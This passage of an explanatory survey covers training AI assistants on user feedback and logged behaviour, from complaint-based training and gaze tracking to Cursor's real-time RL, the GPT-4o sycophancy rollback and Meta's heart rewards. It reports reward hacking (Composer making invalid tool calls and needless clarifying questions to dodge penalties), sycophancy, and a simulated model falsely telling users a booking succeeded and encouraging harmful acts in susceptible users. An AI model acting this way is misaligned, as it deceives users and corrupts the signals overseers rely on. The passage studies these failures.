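| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, but using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Training on the user's complaint gave the best scores of the three kinds of training on MT-Bench's short questions and the worst on WildBench's long ones, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. With the LMSYS data, using complaints again lowered both models' WildBench scores, but it improved only Vicuna's score on MT-Bench.

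Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Data aimed at a model's failures may help with easy tasks but not with much harder ones. Or the complaints may teach a model to guess at wishes that users haven't stated, which is unhelpful when the request is already complete. The second explanation fits the way the training works. In the case of the user who wanted a shorter Instagram bio, the weaker model is trained on the original request, which doesn't mention length, together with a short bio. It learns to be brief without being asked. That may be a good guess when the next request is vague, but not when the user asks for a detailed report in six sections.

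In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (September 2026) defend the value of users' complaints. They planted errors in answers to 500 hard questions, for example by deleting a crucial condition from a database command. A model then tried to improve each answer, with or without simulated user feedback. The table shows how often it fixed the planted error.

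| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B (a smaller model) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Points out the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Explains how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

With feedback from real conversations, Gemini resolved 89% of complaints, up from 70%, and Qwen resolved 53%, up from 26%. These figures are less certain than those for the planted errors, because the AI judge that decided whether each new answer had dealt with the complaint agreed only weakly with a person (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81). Models would also be expected to resolve a complaint more often after reading it. Still, the result shows that users' messages contain information that the models often couldn't infer on their own.

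The researchers then asked a strong AI judge to compare the answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. On the real conversations, the judge chose the corrected answer only 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. Judges tended to miss the errors that models couldn't fix without feedback, and they favoured changes of style. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that tests with AI judges, which Liu and colleagues also used, have hidden the value of feedback.

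That is a serious problem for anyone who measures progress with AI judges, including DRIFT's developers. But it doesn't fully explain Liu and colleagues' results, because the same kind of judge gave higher scores to models trained on complaints when the questions were short. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also improved individual answers rather than training a model. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The assistant should rewrite that recipe, but it shouldn't learn to give vegan recipes to everyone who asks for pasta. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question. Liu and colleagues didn't filter complaints this way, so their models may have learned many individual users' wishes as general rules.

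### Do people intervene to get a better answer?

All these methods assume that a user who objects to an answer is trying to get a more satisfying one. Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, write this premise as a formula. Let R(y, x) be a user's satisfaction with answer y to request x. If y₀ is the answer before the user's feedback, y₁ the answer after it, and x the original request, then

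average of [R(y₁, x) − R(y₀, x)] > 0

This is plausible, since people would have little reason to keep giving feedback if it usually made the answers worse. But the premise is only about the average. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 70 lead to an answer the user likes 2 points more than the earlier one, 20 make no difference, and 10 lead to an answer the user likes 3 points less. The average gain is (140 − 30) / 100 = 1.1 points, so the premise is true even though 30 replies didn't improve the answer. A developer who treats every reply as proof that the earlier answer was worse will mislabel some of those 30.

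In the pasta recipe example, the user may have learned halfway through the conversation that a guest is vegan. In that case the goal changed, and the first recipe was a good answer to the original request. But if the user was vegan all along, the original request didn't mention it. The messages might be identical in both cases.

A follow-up message can also be the next step in a task. A runner who accepts the advice to skip a race may ask which exercises to do instead. The answer about exercises would be a poor reply to the question about racing, even though the runner was happy with both answers. It would be wrong to infer from the second question that the first answer failed. Search engineers make the same mistake when they treat every new query as a sign that the last click failed.

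Finally, the user may be wrong. Suppose an assistant correctly warns the runner not to race with sharp pain, then gives in when the runner insists that such pain is harmless. The runner may well be more satisfied, so the premise holds, but the second answer is worse. WildReward's filter would catch a mistaken objection to a refusal but not this one, so the correct warning would get a low score. Some models have behaved worse after training on users' reactions.

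A conversation can be satisfying even if the agent fails the task, and even when nobody argues. For *GAUGE* (2026), three people rated how satisfying 150 test conversations with task-performing agents were. The agents had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations rated satisfying, almost the same as the 57.3% failure rate for the whole sample. The raters were outsiders, but they agreed closely with each other.

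UPSHIFT averages out these exceptions. Its software records a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing, for the first answer in a session and for a later one written after feedback. It subtracts the first set from the second and averages the difference over all of a user's sessions. It then adds a fraction of this average to the activations when the model answers the same user's next question. If someone keeps asking for missing steps in different conversations, that preference should remain in the average, while one-off changes, such as those made for a vegan guest, should mostly cancel out.

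The researchers tested this on 40 simulated users. A language model played each user based on a public LinkedIn profile, and another model with the same profile judged the answers. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's average Elo rating from 1,364 to 1,605, which corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons. But in a separate test with five of the users, a user's own average beat other users' averages by only 32 to 72 points. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from changes most of the simulated users wanted.

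Simulated users also don't change their goals, for example after learning that a guest is vegan, unless someone programs them to. The experiment therefore shows that the method can pick up a stable preference, but it doesn't test the premise on people whose goals change. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that if a person's feedback has nothing in common across sessions, the average may cancel out conflicting preferences or reflect only the tasks that person happened to bring.

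### Mouse and eye movements

Most users don't write anything that usably shows what they thought of an answer, so some researchers look for evidence in how people read. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, collected 1,336 questions from 59 crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers asked AI models about topics they had chosen, while software recorded their mouse movements and used their webcams to estimate where they were looking. In 695 cases, they saw two answers side by side and said which they preferred. The researchers then tried to predict these preferences from the mouse and gaze data.

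| Information used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Text of the question and answers | 55% |
| Text length and gaze | 61% |
| Text length and mouse | 63% |
| Text length, mouse and gaze | 64% |

Guessing which of two answers a person preferred would be right about half the time. People tended to prefer the answer they spent longer on and read further into. Mouse activity was most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through, while gaze was more informative for short ones.

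The 64% may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measures by looking at all the data, including the comparisons they later used for testing. When they used every measure, accuracy was 61%. That is still better than using the text alone, but it means nearly two in five choices were predicted incorrectly.

Reading time is easier to interpret here than in a search log, because the same person is reading two answers to the same question. An ordinary chat gives only one answer to each question, so a long read is as ambiguous as a long visit to a web page. The researchers partly addressed this by also predicting whether people preferred the current answer to the previous one, with 63% accuracy, though on only 248 examples. The workers also had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and rate every answer, so they probably read more carefully than someone who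 wants a quick fact. Layout affected reading time too, since people read the answer on the left faster than the one on the right.

Chang and colleagues also used the predictions to train eight small models. An AI judge scoring answers out of 10 found an average improvement of 0.35 points when the models were trained on predictions from mouse data, compared with 0.11 when they were trained on the workers' stated preferences. Oddly, the predictions of people's choices worked better than the choices themselves. The researchers attribute this to their training method, which could give more weight to confident predictions, whereas the stated preferences had no confidence levels. Companies could record mouse movements from everyone who uses a chat website, including people who never write a second message. Chang and colleagues warn that their results might encourage some companies to do so without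 consent.

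## What assistants learned when rewarded by logged behaviour

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, retrains its Composer model on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer writes and edits code inside a programmer's project. Cursor (2026) announced in August that SpaceX had bought the company, and Constantin's *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026) gives the editor's new name as Grok Build.

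Developers mostly train coding models on simulated tasks. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person giving the instructions isn't. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that Cursor trains on real users to avoid the errors of simulated ones. The loop works as follows:

1. Cursor releases the current version of Composer, and the editor records how people respond to its work.
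2. Software turns billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from these interactions into reward signals.
3. A training algorithm adjusts the model to earn higher rewards.
4. Cursor runs the new version on a set of test tasks to check that it hasn't become much worse at anything.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and starts again.

Speed matters because users react to one particular version of the model. Training on data from an older version might keep correcting a fault that the model no longer has.

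In a randomised test of Composer 1.5, the code it edited stayed in people's projects 2.28% more often, and people sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. These changes are small. If the second figure is relative and 10% of follow-up messages had been dissatisfied, the share would fall to about 9.7%. Composer also responded 10.3% faster, which may have reduced complaints, and an edit can stay in a project because nobody has noticed what is wrong with it.

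### Two ways to avoid a bad score

The same training also taught Composer to raise its reward without writing better code, which is known as reward hacking.

Composer reads files and runs commands by writing tool calls, which are instructions for other software to carry out. At first Cursor discarded every example in which the tool call was invalid. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because that way it never received a negative reward.

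Suppose a success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of completing a task, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4. An invalid call earns 0, so it is the better choice whenever the chance of success is below 50%.

Discarding these examples would also make Composer look better than it was. Suppose it completes 90% of 80 easy tasks and 30% of 20 hard ones, or 78 of the 100. If it instead makes invalid calls on all the hard tasks, it completes only 72, but the hard tasks are dropped from the data and its measured success rate rises to 90%. A service's satisfaction figures rise in the same way when unhappy users leave, except that here the model controlled which records disappeared.

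Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and counting them as failures. In the invented example, an invalid call would then earn −1, which is less than trying would earn.

Composer also learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user for clarification. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, so a single question of this kind would look like good behaviour. The problem was visible only in the totals, as a steep fall in the share of responses containing edits.

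No log can record what would have happened if Composer had made the edit instead of asking, so the developer has to decide how to score a question. With the scores above, if a question scores 0, asking is better than any edit with less than a 50% chance of success. If the developer deducts 0.2 points for the user's time, Composer should edit whenever the chance is above 40%, because an edit with a 40% chance scores 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 on average, the same as a question. This doesn't explain why the editing rate kept falling. Jackson and colleagues attribute that to a quirk in their reward formula. They changed the formula and the rate stabilised, but they don't describe the quirk or the new formula.

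### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is a bigger risk when a model trains on a live product, because it can exploit any flaw in how the company collects and scores the data, but they argue that it is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and will object, so each attempted hack alerts the company to a flaw.

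This is convincing for faults that people notice quickly. Someone who asked for a working login page will complain if they get a broken one. It is less convincing for faults that take time to appear. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months. Cursor also found the unnecessary questions by monitoring the editing rate, not through a user's complaint.

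Cheating in simulations is sometimes detected. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which an agent deletes a feature from a program and Composer has to rebuild it. In one case, Composer worked out part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct the interface it needed. Cursor's monitoring tools caught both cases. Real users might not have reported them, because someone who has lost code may be happy to get it back from a cache.

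Cursor had already trained an earlier model, Tab, on live use. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing a suggestion earns an average of

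0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make a suggestion only when p is above 25%. Composer's reward made it too easy to avoid acting, but here Cursor chose the point at which doing nothing becomes the better option. The actual reward is more complicated and also takes the size of the suggestion into account.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model made 1,000 suggestions and people accepted 300, the new one would make 790 and people would accept 38.4% of them, or about 303. Programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before but reject 487 instead of 700. That is an improvement if accepted suggestions are useful, though people can also accept a suggestion and then have to correct it.

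### The GPT-4o update

Coding assistants have an advantage here, because code that doesn't work eventually causes trouble, while conversation often has no such check. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

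The update included several changes, among them a reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and others involving memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably added to the problem because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

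A useful signal can do harm if it gets too much weight. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while 50% of users would give the honest answer a thumbs-up and 90% would give one to the flattering answer. Let w be the weight on the thumbs data, so that

reward = main score + w × share of thumbs-up

When w is 0.3, the honest answer scores 0.95 and the flattering answer scores 0.87. Raising w to 0.7 puts the flattering answer ahead, 1.23 to 1.15, although the users haven't changed.

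The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those the company required before a launch measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model in a randomised test and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they didn't specifically identify sycophancy. OpenAI chose to go with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions and released the update.

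The randomised test was poorly suited to catching this problem. OpenAI's randomised tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which version people prefer, and how much they use the product. A model trained to earn more thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. Usage could also rise without better answers if people come back for flattery. The Decoder, summarising reporting by the New York Times, says the share of people who returned each day or week had become a key measure of ChatGPT's success.

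OpenAI completed the release on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday, partly from users' feedback, that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. This partly supports Cursor's argument, since real users helped expose the fault. But the earlier test also involved real users, and OpenAI had decided to release the new version because of their reactions.

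Afterwards OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the user tests looked good. It also planned to give its testers' impressions more weight and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early. It still called user feedback critical to its decisions, but accepted responsibility for interpreting it correctly.

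### Hearts and goodbyes

Researchers had warned of such problems before the update. For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small model on approval from simulated users. In one scenario, the model tried to book a flight and got an error message that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In another, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement, and the model learned to recognise those users and encourage them, while treating everyone else properly. The simulations showed that training on approval could produce such behaviour, but not how often real users would reward it.

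A later test at Meta used real people. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can mark a reply with a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They then trained three versions of a chatbot using rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts, changing only the weight given to predicted hearts. They randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

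| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. Training the chatbot to earn hearts therefore taught it to say goodbye. At the highest weight on hearts, it sometimes did so turn after turn, mostly to people whose messages were unclear.

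Hearts are rare, so the 28% increase adds few of them. In a million replies, the number of hearts would rise from about 1,000 to 1,280, while the number of replies containing "bye" would rise from 7,200 to 28,000, or about 74 extra goodbyes for each extra heart. Some of those goodbyes were presumably welcome.

Hearts were a reasonable choice of signal. People who gave them more often on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week later. Across ten earlier chatbots, the reward model's average score also correlated at 0.95 with the rate at which users gave hearts. But nobody had trained those ten to earn hearts, and a measure that predicts reactions to ordinary replies very well can predict them poorly once a model is trained to score well on it. The reward model was also bad at telling true answers from false ones.

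Both versions of Meta's chatbot trained on hearts ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did, because people give hearts when a conversation is over. Composer had learned to ask too many questions, because asking let it avoid a penalty. Neither change came from better information about when users needed a question.

### A small model and its polite users

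These companies could inspect their models and correct the training. In a November 2026 study, *Learning through Discernment*, Sirisilp Kongsilp examined what happens when a model keeps learning with nobody checking. A small language model did 30 shopping tasks a day in a simulated online shop, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as successes. Kongsilp repeated this with different judges, in 127 runs of 14 days to a year across two benchmarks.

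When the model was rewarded based on the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When it was rewarded based on its own ratings of its work, its score rose almost as fast but then fell. In five runs of a year each, in which the model also had access to what the user had said, its average score peaked at 52 and ended at 5.

A separate program that read only users' reactions did better at first, while the simulated users reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made them behave more like real people, who sometimes thank an assistant for a failed attempt. When the model bought nothing, one user replied, "That's perfectly fine, thank you so much for trying to help me!" The program gave this its highest score. In three of five runs, the model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its score fell to 3 or less the next day. By then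 it had stopped buying anything, and it never recovered.

A few mistakes can do this much damage because a weak model has few successes to learn from. Suppose the model succeeds at 4 of its 30 tasks, and 10 of the 26 failures end with polite thanks. In Kongsilp's tests, this program recognised about 70% of plain acceptances and mistook about 16% of polite complaints and give-ups for success. At those rates, it would accept about 2.8 real successes and 1.6 failures, so more than a third of the examples the model learned from that night would be failures. A better model would fail less often, so the program would mistake fewer failures for successes.

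Kongsilp's next version first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict. It classed only 1% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, but recognised 59% of plain acceptances. In the invented example, about 4% of the lessons would now be wrong. On day 14, four of the five runs scored between 53 and 60, close to the 63 scored by the runs that used the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite give-up on the first night.

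The four successful runs then declined too, to between 36 and 44 on day 30 and between 9 and 22 on day 60. Users' politeness can't explain this, because at most 10% of these runs' lessons were failures. The cause may be too few lessons, since these runs had only about two a day, compared with at least 20 for the true outcome. But some earlier runs with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp suggests limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day. If those runs also decline, too few lessons is probably the cause.

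Sincere thanks can also mislead a model when the user doesn't know what happened. In a customer-service test, the model had to change records in a database that the customer couldn't see. One customer asked it to cancel all their flights and thanked it warmly, although it hadn't completed the task. The program classified such reactions correctly, but 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days of learning from these conversations, the larger of the two models tested saw its success rate on airline tasks fall from 25% to 2%, whereas the rate rose from 28% to 35% when the model learned from true outcomes. Even then, most of the successes involved airlines, and the model got worse at telecoms tasks, which it never practised.

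All the users were simulated, and both models were tiny by current standards. On the shopping tasks, the model mainly learned to complete a purchase rather than choose better products, so one bad habit could ruin its score. A large model learning subtler skills might decline more slowly or not at all. The customer-service result is likely to apply more widely, because customers' reactions can't teach a model what the customers don't know, even if it interprets those reactions perfectly.

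### Copying how people browse

An assistant can also copy what people do, which avoids the need to judge their reactions. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (Jiang, Peng and colleagues, July 2026) describes BrowserBC, a project that turned recordings of people using websites into written instructions for AI agents. Copying the clicks themselves works badly, because a button may have moved by the next visit.

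BrowserBC first removes misclicks, idle waits and repeated attempts from a recording, and splits the rest into meaningful steps. A language model then writes a "skill", which describes when the procedure applies, what to do, how to tell whether it is working and when to stop. A skill for producing a shop's sales report, for example, covers setting the dates, grouping the orders by month and including only completed ones. BrowserBC merges similar skills and gives an agent the relevant ones when it starts a task.

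| | Without skills | With skills |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed on copies of websites (258 tasks) | 60.5% | 81.4% |
| Tasks completed on live websites (152 tasks) | 32.9% | 68.4% |
| Average number of actions on the copied websites | 31.2 | 22.7 |

The agent used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without the skills. It took fewer actions with them, which suggests that it didn't copy many of people's detours, or at least that the skills saved more steps than they added. But in a smaller study of desktop tasks, some skills included an extra check that only slowed the agent down. The people in the recordings may have made these checks out of habit, or the model that wrote the skills may have added them, and the study doesn't separate the two. Agents also did worse when they had to follow a skill regardless of what was on the page, completing 77.5% of tasks on the copied websites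 instead of 81.4%.

BrowserBC could remove detours because every recording came with a written task stating what the person was trying to do. For the live websites, it used demonstrations that someone had verified, sometimes along with the benchmark's own marking criteria. The skills also came from tasks that were the same as, or closely related to, those the agent attempted. The results are therefore good evidence that an agent benefits from a clear demonstration of a similar task, but much weaker evidence for the project's larger ambition of learning from internet users' ordinary browsing, which has no task attached.

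A program can't reliably tell a detour from a necessary step without information about the task. If someone labelled the knee-pain log "find exercises for runner's knee", a program might remove the shoe search as a distraction, even if worn-out shoes were causing the pain. A habit is harder to remove than a misclick because it can look like part of the method. Someone who always checks three shops before buying may be looking for the lowest price, or may just enjoy comparing them.

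Combining recordings from many people should remove habits that only a few of them have, but it won't remove those that most people share, such as clicking the top result because it comes first. Researchers could test for this by asking people to add a harmless but pointless step to some of their demonstrations and counting how often it turned up in the skills.
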